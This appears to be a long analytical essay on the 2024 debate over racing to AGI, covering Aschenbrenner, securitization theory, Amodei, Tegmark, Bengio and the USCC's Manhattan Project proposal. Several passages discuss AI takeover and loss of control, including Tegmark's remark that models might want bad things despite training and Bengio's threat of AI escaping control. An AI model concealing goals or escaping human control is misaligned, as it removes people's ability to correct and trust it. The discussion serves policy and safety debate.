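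A ban could also fail for a reason that Aschenbrenner had not emphasised. One commenter feared that if governments restricted large data centres, researchers would look for ways to build powerful AI with less computing power, as the war on drugs had encouraged new and stronger drugs. Bensinger agreed, and was confident that people could in principle build world-threatening AI with far less computing power than OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Such AI would undermine The Project too, since the US could not keep a monopoly on something that took so little computing power to build. He hoped a ban might buy a few decades for alignment research and for making humans more intelligent, but he called MIRI's own plan "a massive longshot".

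Mowshowitz was more hopeful than Aschenbrenner about a deal with China, though still not very hopeful. He put the chance that no good deal existed at about 60%, or 80% if he included the chance that governments would fail to recognise one. Aschenbrenner feared that either side could break out of a treaty and win. Mowshowitz pointed out that this would take enormous, conspicuous amounts of computing power, which might make cheating detectable. He thought there was at least a 50% chance that the two countries could in theory make an agreement hold.

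Mowshowitz also traced part of the disagreement to decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose. Aschenbrenner seemed to him to use causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. An American leader who reasons this way treats China's decision as fixed and races in case China does. Under functional decision theory, the leader would instead consider what would follow if everyone who reasons the same way made the same decision. Two governments that expected to reason alike could then both hold back, because each would see that its decision to race implied that the other would race too. This is a reason for hope only if the two governments do reason alike, and Mowshowitz offered no evidence that they do.

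Mowshowitz also expected a Chinese victory to be less terrible than Aschenbrenner did, provided China could control its AI. He much preferred an American victory, but put only about a 25% chance on a Chinese one being dystopian in a way that an American one would not be. He considered everyone losing the worst outcome, so he was less willing to accept extra risk to beat China. Still, he admitted that better plans were hard to find. He thought everyone would probably die if Aschenbrenner and Bensinger were each right that the other's plan was impractical and nobody found a third.

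### Doubts about the trend lines

Aschenbrenner's best-known chart showed effective compute rising in a straight line. Labels on the right compared AI systems to schoolchildren of increasing age and, at the top, to an AI researcher. Several readers objected to the labels. Yudkowsky agreed that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but only because nobody knew enough to rule it out, including how far up the chart human-level research was. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, thought GPT-4 had far more stored knowledge than any high-school student but was worse at handling new problems than a preschooler. Kerry Vaughan-Rowe added that GPT-4 was so bad at reasoning and planning that attempts to build agents with it had achieved nothing.

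In the essay, Aschenbrenner expected "unhobbling" to fix many of the weaknesses Vaughan-Rowe raised, so GPT-4's failures as an agent did not show what a later model with better tools could do. This does not answer Yudkowsky, because extending the line on the chart shows how much effective compute developers will have but not what abilities it will give them. Mowshowitz treated these as separate questions. He was 85% confident that the trends in computing power and similar measures would continue for some time, but only about 50% confident that they would produce roughly the abilities Aschenbrenner expected. A prediction market he had set up put the chance of a drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027 at 33%.

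Another doubt was whether developers would run out of training data, since the best models had already used a large share of the text on the internet. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner replied that current models learn inefficiently because they skim huge amounts of text, whereas people stop to think, discuss what they have read and work through practice problems. He also noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that data would not be a serious obstacle, and added that any lab with a solution would keep it secret. This is reasonable, but outsiders could not check it. In August, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

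Nathan Delisle, a University of Chicago writer, later compared Aschenbrenner's estimates with public data up to June 2025. In *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* (2025), he found the estimates mostly held up, though he warned this kind of work is inherently noisy. This result counts against critics who dismissed the numbers as guesswork, but a forecast can be right about growth in computing power and still be wrong about when AI can do a researcher's job.

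Other readers questioned what would follow if the timeline was right. Steve Newman, who writes the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?*, thought that anyone who accepted Aschenbrenner's premises should mostly accept his conclusions. But he did not believe in anything like a 2030 timeline, and stressed how hard alignment would be if things moved that fast. The blogger Sam Harsimony doubted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He expected rivals to catch up quickly, thought a few years was too short to build the necessary weapons, and called disabling an enemy's nuclear arsenal in time a pipe dream. Mowshowitz disagreed and was 90% confident that a few months' lead would be enough once true superintelligence existed, though he admitted he could not say in detail how it would defeat nuclear weapons.

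### The risk of waking China

Harsimony also warned that talk of a race could start one, and that any competent Chinese government would read the essay. A LessWrong commenter called this the biggest problem with the project. The commenter thought publishing the essay online was as likely to help China as the United States if superintelligence was near and it mattered who won. They also suspected that Beijing would act faster and more competently than Washington if it took even a tenth of the argument seriously.

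Bensinger made this worry more serious because he thought the Chinese government had remarkably little appetite for AGI, and that a race would make it more worried about being left behind or losing power than excited about winning. If so, Aschenbrenner was urging his readers to race a country that was not yet racing. Mowshowitz considered this the biggest risk in Aschenbrenner's approach, including his decision to publish. Other critiques, such as *Against Aschenbrenner*, went further and objected to treating AGI as a matter of national security at all.

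Aschenbrenner expected the American and Chinese governments to grasp the stakes soon, with or without his essay. But by his own reasoning a few months could decide who won, so it would matter if the essay alerted Beijing a few months sooner. Mowshowitz suggested that a government that understood the situation might quietly improve security at the labs, learn what they were doing and do little else, to avoid alerting its rivals. The Project would be much harder to hide because, as the LessWrong commenter pointed out, too many people were watching the top American researchers for them to disappear to New Mexico for three years unnoticed.

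Some people doubted that silence would help. One commenter replied that American policy had treated China as an adversary since about 2010, so the rivalry depended little on an essay. Another, discussing whether to talk openly about AI's threat to nuclear deterrence, thought war would probably be less likely if more people understood the strategic situation. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, wanted governments to talk in particular about the danger that a nuclear power might bomb another country's data centres as soon as its spies reported that the AI there could improve itself. Mowshowitz thought this usually wouldn't happen, because AI would improve gradually and no country would know exactly when to strike, but he was less sure about Taiwan.

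Manheim considered the geopolitics the least well supported part of the essay. He noted that Aschenbrenner had attached many caveats to his forecasts of AI capabilities but described only one way governments would respond. Dubach later similarly found the essay's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to tighten security, but Dubach pointed to commercial deals and looser export controls.

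## Summer 2024: the objection to treating AGI as a national security emergency

On July 15, 2024, an author posting as GideonF published *Against Aschenbrenner* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most early critics of *Situational Awareness* asked whether the United States could win the race safely, but *Against Aschenbrenner* objected to presenting AGI as a contest between nations at all. It relied on securitization theory, an approach to international relations that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book.

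### How an issue becomes an emergency

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival. A speaker with enough authority declares that something threatens the existence of the "referent object", the theory's term for whatever the audience wants to protect, and proposes a solution that goes beyond normal politics. If the audience accepts the claim, governments can take measures that people would not have tolerated before, such as confining them to their homes during Covid. The attempt fails without that acceptance, even if the threat is real.

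Whether a threat is treated as a national security emergency does not depend only on how many people it kills. GideonF imagined a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people in the neighbouring country every year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. He accepted that material facts make some threats easier to securitize, but he thought persuasion was decisive.

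According to *When is securitization morally required?*, leaders may securitize a threat, meaning treat it as an emergency, when they expect this to be the best way of dealing with it, but they have a duty to do so only once plausible, less harmful alternatives have failed. Governments had hardly tried any alternatives for AGI by 2024, so Aschenbrenner had to argue that the alternatives would fail.

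### Nathan Sears and the control of atomic energy

The referent object is usually a state, but it can be a whole civilisation or humanity. Buzan and Wæver used "macrosecuritization" for emergencies declared on behalf of these larger groups. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states so rarely act on emergencies declared on behalf of humanity. He died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, just after finishing it. A tribute on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the dissertation's abstract.

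Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, had already proposed a security policy built around the survival of humanity. His dissertation described two rival accounts of the same danger. In the first, the technology threatens everyone, so all states should restrain themselves. In the second, national account, the threat is a rival who might get the technology first. No world authority can speak for humanity, so the great powers in effect choose between the two, and when they choose the national account, they fear each other more than the shared threat. Sears studied three cases closely: atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI. GideonF listed seven more that Sears covered in less detail, and reported that the national account had prevailed in every significant failure. He counted the ozone hole, nuclear winter, non-proliferation and biological weapons as full or partial successes.

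The atomic case began in January 1946, when the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out how to control nuclear energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their report that March proposed that a global authority manage every part of the nuclear fuel cycle that bore on weapons, and that individual countries keep only the peaceful uses. Bernard Baruch presented a plan based on the report to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a phrase that gave Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) its title. Baruch claimed to speak for humanity, and his plan would have stopped every state from making its own bombs.

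The great powers did not accept Baruch's plan. The United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not agree to stop working on one until the Americans gave theirs up. In 1946 Congress also passed an Atomic Energy Act that barred exchanges of scientific information, which undercut Baruch's offer abroad. According to Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, the Soviet Union twice refused the majority's reports, and the majority found the Soviet counter-proposal of June 1947 inadequate. The commission gave up after nearly two years.

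Even so, the attempt went further than we would expect if national rivalry were automatic. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe's review of the years 1944 to 1951, found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

It is harder to show that the national account caused the plan to fail. A country without the bomb had good reason to distrust a country that had one, whatever account either gave. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) found the existing explanations for such failures unconvincing, partly because scholars had neglected unsuccessful cases. They proposed studying instead how talk of extinction changes people's sense of humanity's future. They also judged that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons had succeeded, so the cases GideonF counts as partial successes qualify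 only by a generous standard.

It is also unclear who should speak for humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credited Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but they asked in their subtitle whether the idea meant safeguarding humanity or "globalising power".

### The case against the essay's narrative

GideonF argued that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was a clear example of the national account. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in it and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one unambiguously meant the danger that AGI poses to everyone, while three described an "existential race" with China. Two of the three principles of "AGI realism" were about the United States. He also pointed to Aschenbrenner's greatest worry, the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights. Aschenbrenner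 saw the thief as the danger there, and the intelligence explosion itself as something to get through first.

The passages support GideonF's narrower claim that Aschenbrenner asks readers to fear China more than the technology. Word counts are crude evidence, since an author can fear something without naming it often, and Aschenbrenner did write at length about losing control of AI.

GideonF called the narrative "performative" because he thought The Project was unlikely without a national emergency, so announcing one was a way of campaigning for it. He took the essay's author, a 23-year-old with an investment firm, seriously because experts had shaped such decisions before, successfully on the ozone layer and unsuccessfully on atomic energy. People connected with AI safety already held influential posts, including Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano at the US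 AI Safety Institute. He thought their response to the essay would matter more than anything its author did.

GideonF also saw a contradiction in the plan to use part of an American lead for safety work. Officials would get the lead only if they believed that national survival depended on being ahead, but they would have to stop believing this at the most frightening moment of the race to give up any of the lead.

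He wanted people to present superintelligence itself as the threat and use the alarm to win a moratorium or a single international project. He thought this might be easier than nuclear disarmament was in 1946, because nobody yet had a superintelligence to give up. If two nuclear powers each saw that a rival's superintelligence could defeat their deterrent, they might also prefer that nobody build one.

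Short of that, he preferred ordinary politics, including technical standards, tests for dangerous capabilities and companies' own commitments to match their safeguards to their models' abilities. He argued that a national emergency would push all of these aside. He also thought a pause might be easy to achieve, because if AGI cost so much that only a mobilised government could pay for it, governments could prevent it by declining to mobilise. That argument grows weaker as private companies invest more in data centres.

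### Whether governments would do it anyway

The comment with the most votes came from jacobjacob, who accepted much of Aschenbrenner's analysis and was planning around it. He still thought the essay was written to bring about its own forecast, and pointed to its talk of a small elite who understood, its "inevitable" outcome, and what looked to him like coordinated praise on launch day. Joseph Miller replied that most of these were factual claims, and that anyone who thought them wrong should explain why. *Questionable narratives of "Situational Awareness"* also criticized the essay's writing as nationalistic and propaganda-like, and drew a similar reply, that the critique did not engage with the essay's substance.

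Stephen Clare raised the most serious objection, that GideonF had treated the choice between national and human security as a choice of narrative and left out incentives. Clare argued that if Aschenbrenner was right that a country could break out of a treaty and win, governments would race because of what they stood to gain, whatever language safety thinkers used. Charlie Harrison, another commenter, also thought that military and economic incentives might do at least as much as rhetoric to securitize AGI.

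GideonF admitted that he had missed Aschenbrenner's paragraph on treaties, but replied that its pessimism depended on a particular view of how states behave. Defensive realists, who think states mostly want security rather than dominance, would expect two frightened powers to find a stable balance. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation, but wanted a comparison of the risks on both sides, since a shaky agreement might let the technology spread or help authoritarian governments last. GideonF answered that even if a treaty would be unstable, treating AGI as a national emergency was not necessarily the best remaining choice, because ordinary regulation was still available.

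Sears's own theory gives Clare some support. In it, the outcome depends on the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of domestic groups, and leaders' beliefs. An essay can change beliefs, and a movement may over time strengthen one domestic group, but neither can do much about the balance of power between Washington and Beijing.

A commenter on LessWrong argued that safety advocates should talk to national security officials, even though this would more or less inevitably lead to an AI Manhattan Project. The commenter reasoned that Donald Trump looked likely to return to office, that his running mate, JD Vance, seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause, and that these officials might be the only people able to make Republicans listen. GideonF was also pessimistic about a second Trump administration, but he considered Aschenbrenner's approach among the worst of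 the remaining options. The commenter asked what the alternative was, if neither a pause nor a shared human emergency was likely.

One possible answer was that governments could treat AI as a security matter without taking it over. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argued that Aschenbrenner would be right if AGI were a single oracle and army that obeyed every command. But if AGI were a general input to thousands of products, like most technology that armies use, a government could protect its secrets without controlling the whole industry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar view among scholars. They tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses, but they agree that it could include an arms race in military applications. This argument is weaker for superintelligence, which might be much closer to the single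 oracle.

American officials did adopt the language of security. In Paris in 2025, Vice President Vance warned of hostile foreign adversaries weaponising AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a narrative in the United States that a race already exists, but also a danger that comes from the technology, since the mere possibility of an intelligence explosion could set off an arms race. Clare and GideonF could each have predicted this, so it isn't evidence for one view over the other.

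GideonF conceded that his argument would not persuade someone who believed that cooperation was very hard, that alignment was fairly easy, and that an American lead mattered most. One commenter, Seth Herd, agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives but still thought, with great uncertainty, that Aschenbrenner was more likely to be right about what to do.

### The German bomb as a test

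Two years before Aschenbrenner's essay, Haydn Belfield warned in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that people worried about AI might one day write their own version of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. He thought they would most likely call for an American project out of fear of a Chinese one.

Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. He changed course because he believed Hitler might get the bomb first. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and the refugees from Nazism who joined the American effort saw no reason to think Germany would fall behind. But Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, three months before Groves took command of the Manhattan Project. Its experts expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and armaments factories needed the materials and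 workers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not guarantee that a nuclear reaction would not ignite the atmosphere.

Belfield argued that the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade. That figure assumes the United States would not have funded a crash program in peacetime, which nobody can check. But the American government did need much persuading, and it moved in earnest only after a visiting Australian physicist had won over American scientists and promised Britain's research. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all chose not to run a crash program during the war, which counts against the claim that states will always rush to build a decisive weapon. However, they held back because of the cost and the time it would take, and a government that expected superintelligence within three years would have neither reason.

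His other case was Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s believing that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A secret 1961 estimate put the number at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

Readers objected that Belfield had the benefit of hindsight and had picked two cases that suited him. He accepted much of this, granting that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, and that Americans had also underestimated a rival when they expected the Soviet Union to need ten years for a bomb that took four. He offered the stories as warnings and did not claim that most races are imaginary. He argued that people should be highly confident that a rival has a crash program before they advocate one, and he suggested watching for government spending, large computing sites and top researchers who stop publishing.

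Aschenbrenner could skip this test because his argument depended only on China starting a project in the future, not on one already being under way in 2024. Evidence that China was not yet racing would still have mattered to him, since it would mean the United States had more time.

The German case casts the most doubt on the hope that the leader in a race will slow down once it is safely ahead. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he resigned. According to Belfield, Rotblat was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

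## October 2024: Amodei's democratic coalition and Tegmark's reply

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published a long essay on how AI could improve the world, including a plan for democracies to get ahead of authoritarian governments in advanced AI. He was a much more powerful advocate for that goal than a former OpenAI employee. He ran Anthropic, which researched AI's risks but might also build the technology itself.

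In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoided the term AGI and wrote about "powerful AI", meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Most of the essay is about medicine, poverty and work in a future where everything goes right, so he mostly set aside the danger of misaligned AI and did not try to show that developers would keep control of their models.

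### The entente strategy

Amodei expected AI to improve human health almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy. AI could help either side in a conflict, and it would probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, so that authoritarian states couldn't overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people.

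His "current guess" at how to do this was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly", and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He expected that as more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually decide they were better off taking the same deal. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991".

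Much of Amodei's proposal resembles *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner also wanted a democratic alliance, and both men cited Atoms for Peace. They differ most clearly on who would build the AI. Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge into a government effort at a secure site, while Amodei proposed no state laboratory and asked only for "close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments". Amodei's plan would be easier to start, since companies were already scaling up their models and the United States already restricted chip exports. But it would do less to prevent the theft of model weights, although chip controls could limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run.

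They also offered authoritarian governments different terms. Aschenbrenner would have promised not to interfere in their affairs. Amodei hoped that democracies would use superior AI to provide information that autocrats could not block and to help dissidents organise. He imagined everyone having an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A Chinese leader who trusted Aschenbrenner's offer could accept it and stay in power, but accepting Amodei's would still threaten his rule, which gives him more reason to keep racing.

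### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) replied that the entente strategy was bad for American national security, regardless of one's views on China. He took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. He thought that if the West raced, China almost certainly would too, and both would cut corners on safety.

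Tegmark distinguished an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He called the race to AGI suicidal because he expected AGI to arrive before anyone knew how to align or control it. His argument depends only on that order, not on AGI arriving by a particular date.

Tegmark's evidence was mostly about how poorly research on controlling AI was going. His MIT group had worked on AI safety since 2017, and he thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find a solution in time if companies kept scaling. He wrote that much of what companies called alignment trained language models not to say bad things, but that the models might still want bad things. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to be a language model connected to long-term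 memory, databases and programming tools, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner to control its own AGI. This is a good reason to share a complete solution, but a partial one might also improve a company's products, giving the company a reason to keep it secret.

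Some readers accepted the challenge. The LessWrong commenter Noosphere89 proposed training a model on large datasets of human values before it became capable enough to fool its evaluators. Tegmark replied that the plan contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk. Noosphere89 admitted this but doubted that anyone could produce such proofs for AGI, and preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards so that if one failed, others would still work. Another commenter, who had published a plan for making AI agents review the likely results of major actions, thought competing to build AGI was "not clearly a suicide race" because workable plans existed, but did not think such plans justified rushing ahead.

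Tegmark pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agreed with him that superhuman AI could take over, and differed only in predicting that it would stay under control. That is a large difference, however. Tegmark's evidence was his own judgement as a researcher and the field's slow progress, which support serious doubt about control more than near-certainty that it will fail.

### Safety standards and tool AI

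Tegmark wanted countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defined as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples included self-driving cars, medical research and better energy technology. He thought AGI would add little to these benefits for now, and that a safe version would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

Each government would set its own safety standards, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. Companies would have to show that their products met them. Tegmark noted that regulators require a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year, and he wanted similar numerical guarantees for AGI. Nobody knew how to control AGI, so it would fail the test until someone learned how. He wanted the rules for potentially uncontrollable systems to cover development as well as release, like the rules for biological research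 that could cause a pandemic.

Tegmark expected that once the United States and China had each restrained their own companies, both would have a reason to harmonise their standards and jointly pressure other countries to adopt them.

Several readers objected to the term "tool AI". A commenter named Gordon said most people understood it to mean software that, like a hammer, does nothing on its own, while Tegmark's definition could include an independent agent as long as someone controlled it. Gordon thought this definition reduced the proposal to "build AI safely". Another commenter, Tamsin, warned that even a harmless assistant, if brilliant enough, could write world-ending code for anyone who asked. Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban such unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

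That answer makes the proposal more consistent, but it also demands more sacrifice from countries. It is easy to show that people can control a program that predicts protein shapes, but one commenter asked how regulators should treat o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest model, since nobody seemed able to give a confident numerical guarantee for it. If general assistants fail the test, countries would have to give up some of the most profitable AI products, and the claim that tool AI provides most of the benefit would be much harder to defend.

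### Akash's question about China

Akash, who had asked for a concrete cooperation plan in the summer debate over Aschenbrenner, asked Tegmark what would make him give up on cooperation and support an entente. Akash gave the example of compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible and had much worse safety plans than the United States. He did not think such evidence existed, and he wanted Washington to make a serious attempt at an agreement first. But if the attempt failed, he thought the United States could only try to build AGI first or hope that China changed course.

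Tegmark did not name any such circumstances. He replied that it was a mistake to think either country would hold back only because of an agreement. He argued that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party had any interest in letting a company build something that would disempower it, so each should stop uncontrollable AGI at home whatever the other did. He thought leaders had not yet done so because a well-funded disinformation campaign had convinced them that companies would probably learn to control AGI in time.

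This answers Akash only if both governments become convinced that AGI would be uncontrollable. As with Bensinger's proposed ban, leaders who thought disaster unlikely might still accept the risk to stop a rival. One reader added that a government could impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly developing AGI for its military. Tegmark's plan would then need either trust between the two countries, which takes cooperation, or a shared belief that AGI would very likely escape control, which was the point in dispute.

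Another commenter suggested that fear of AGI could even encourage a race. Officials who believed that researchers could safely study a dangerous system in a laboratory might want one quickly, to learn how worried they should be about a rival's system. Warning them that AGI was dangerous would make them spend more, unless they also came to believe that it could escape.

### Loss of control or lasting authoritarian rule

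One reader, Noosphere89, thought the main disagreement was whether loss of control was a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Noosphere89 said Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and guessed that he put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Amodei's essay gave no such figure for authoritarianism.

A simple inequality shows how the two dangers trade off. Give loss of control a badness of 1, and give dominance by an authoritarian rival a badness between 0 and 1. Assume that every other outcome has a badness of 0. The expected harm of a policy is then the probability of losing control, plus the probability of rival dominance multiplied by its badness. Racing has the lower expected harm only if:

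**added risk of loss of control < reduction in the chance of rival dominance × relative badness of rival dominance**

Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the probability of losing control by 0.15 and lowers the probability of rival dominance by 0.20. If rival dominance is half as bad as losing control, the benefit of racing is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, which is less than the added harm of 0.15, so racing is worse. If rival dominance is 0.9 times as bad, the benefit is 0.18, and racing is better. The break-even point is 0.75 times as bad. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about racing because one of them thinks a permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction.

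Tegmark mainly disputed the probabilities. He told Noosphere89 that building AGI without a convincing way to control it would be crazy even for someone who considered dictatorship much more likely than extinction. If China could not control its AGI either, as one of Aschenbrenner's critics had argued that summer, there would be little risk of Chinese dominance for racing to prevent, and the right side of the inequality would shrink towards zero. Tegmark thought both countries should instead keep building controllable tools and deterring each other with nuclear weapons.

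Another commenter noticed that this can make people seem to disagree about dictatorship when they really disagree about whether humans will keep control of AI. The overall chance of permanent authoritarianism is the chance that humans keep control multiplied by the chance of authoritarianism if they do. Suppose two people both think authoritarianism is 50% likely if humans keep control. If one puts the chance of keeping control at 90% and the other at 10%, their overall estimates are 45% and 5%, although both are equally afraid of what dictators would do with AI.

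The inequality also depends on what China does if the United States holds back. A reader who knew some game theory pointed out that if China would certainly race anyway, the United States might do best to race even when an AI takeover was highly likely, because only the risk that American racing adds counts against it. If the chance of losing control is 60% without an American race and 65% with one, the added risk is 0.05, and racing passes the test even with a badness of 0.5. Tegmark would answer that China races because the United States does, but his post gave little evidence for this beyond his prediction. A fuller analysis would need a payoff table for both countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) later modelled the race as a series of interactions between them.

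How bad it would be for the United States to lose the race also depends on what an American victory would bring. Some commenters doubted that the country would remain a democracy if its president controlled an extremely powerful AI. Amodei took up this danger in a 2026 essay. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he asked democracies not to use AI in ways that made them more like their autocratic adversaries.

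### Bengio's plan for shared control

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, refused to choose between the two dangers. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024) appeared in a collection by the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy programme, alongside contributions from General David Petraeus and the former defense secretary Mark Esper. Bengio took Aschenbrenner's forecast seriously, citing *Situational Awareness* for the possibility of superintelligence following AGI within months or a few years.

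Bengio described four threats:

- Adversaries could use AI to attack with weapons of mass destruction or through computer networks.
- Personalised persuasion could undermine democratic elections and debate.
- Whoever controlled the first superintelligence could become powerful enough to stop all competitors and escape the law.
- Humans could lose control of AI, through carelessness or because someone wanted this to happen.

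Bengio warned that addressing one threat without the others could be "a monumental mistake". In particular, racing to beat an adversary to AGI could make the other three threats worse. This complicates the inequality, which counts a foreign dictatorship but not the chance that racing produces one at home. But Bengio also thought totalitarian governments might accidentally let an AI escape control because they are bad at correcting their own mistakes. If so, preventing a rival's dominance would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

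Bengio wanted far more government involvement than Amodei asked for. He considered outright nationalisation unlikely at the time, but suggested partnerships in which companies did most advanced work under a "secured governmental umbrella" and sold safe products based on it. This could look much like Aschenbrenner's The Project, but Bengio wanted several countries to share authority so that no person, company or government could use superintelligence for its own ends. He suggested a network of nonprofit laboratories in different countries, and pointed to CERN, the European physics laboratory that governments created by treaty. He also wanted large investments in AI with safety guarantees, to deliver solutions before companies reached AGI.

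His plan had a serious timing problem, because he thought that AGI might be only a few years away and that the necessary laws and institutions could also take years to create. He also acknowledged that there was no reliable way to check whether a country was obeying an AI treaty. He hoped that controls built into AI chips could eventually provide one, since only a few companies make the most important hardware. Until then, a government that joined his network would have to trust that the other members had no secret project.

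In the version on his website, Bengio added that shared governance could reassure nuclear-armed authoritarian governments that feared losing the race and might do anything to keep power. Amodei's strategy would isolate those governments and confront them with a superior military, whereas Bengio's would give them a reason to accept limits before anyone won the race, if they believed the other members would accept the same limits.

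## November 2024: the US–China Commission's recommendation and the response

The month after Amodei published his plan, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official American body, asked Congress to race for AGI. Its annual report, released on November 19, 2024, listed the Manhattan Project proposal first among its recommendations. The proposal took up a few sentences of the nearly 800-page report.

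Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Its twelve members can only advise Congress. In 2024 they made 32 recommendations and singled out ten as the most important. The government later took a different course.

The members approved the report unanimously after six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, but this is weaker evidence of support for an AGI program than it seems. One hearing in February, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), was devoted to emerging technology, while others covered subjects as varied as consumer safety and the Middle East. The members also voted on the report as a whole, so some may have cared little about AGI.

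### What the Commission asked for

The Commission wanted a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It asked Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Companies that build data centres spend large sums long before they earn anything back, and a multiyear contract would give them a reliable customer.

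It also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was not part of the movement for a pause, explained the rating that week in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The government would get priority on every AI chip Nvidia sold and on the chips already in American data centres. It could also claim priority for AI models, for the services of companies that collect training data, and for equipment such as electrical transformers. It could not seize private property, but Ball still thought the rating came close to giving it command-and-control power over anything the program needed. He could imagine the program's cost reaching hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years.

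The Manhattan Project had begun with an ordinary priority rating to avoid attracting attention, whereas the Commission publicly asked for top priority. The Commission did not name a budget, a deadline or anyone to run the program.

Readers had to guess how the project would work. In *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter expected government contracts to soon provide much of the three biggest labs' revenue, leading to "soft nationalization". The commenter then decided that this assumed some competence, and that the executive branch might instead choose one lab for political reasons, give it a lot of money under a vague contract and fail to supervise it. That outcome would have the speed of a crash program without the government control that Aschenbrenner had wanted.

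### Whether China was racing

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued for urgency. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters (Martina and Tong, 2024). He added that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the global balance of power.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the report for evidence of this race and published his findings the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not answer his request for comment. Lovely argued that if the Commission had solid evidence that China was racing, it should have included it in the report, but he did not claim that China was definitely not racing.

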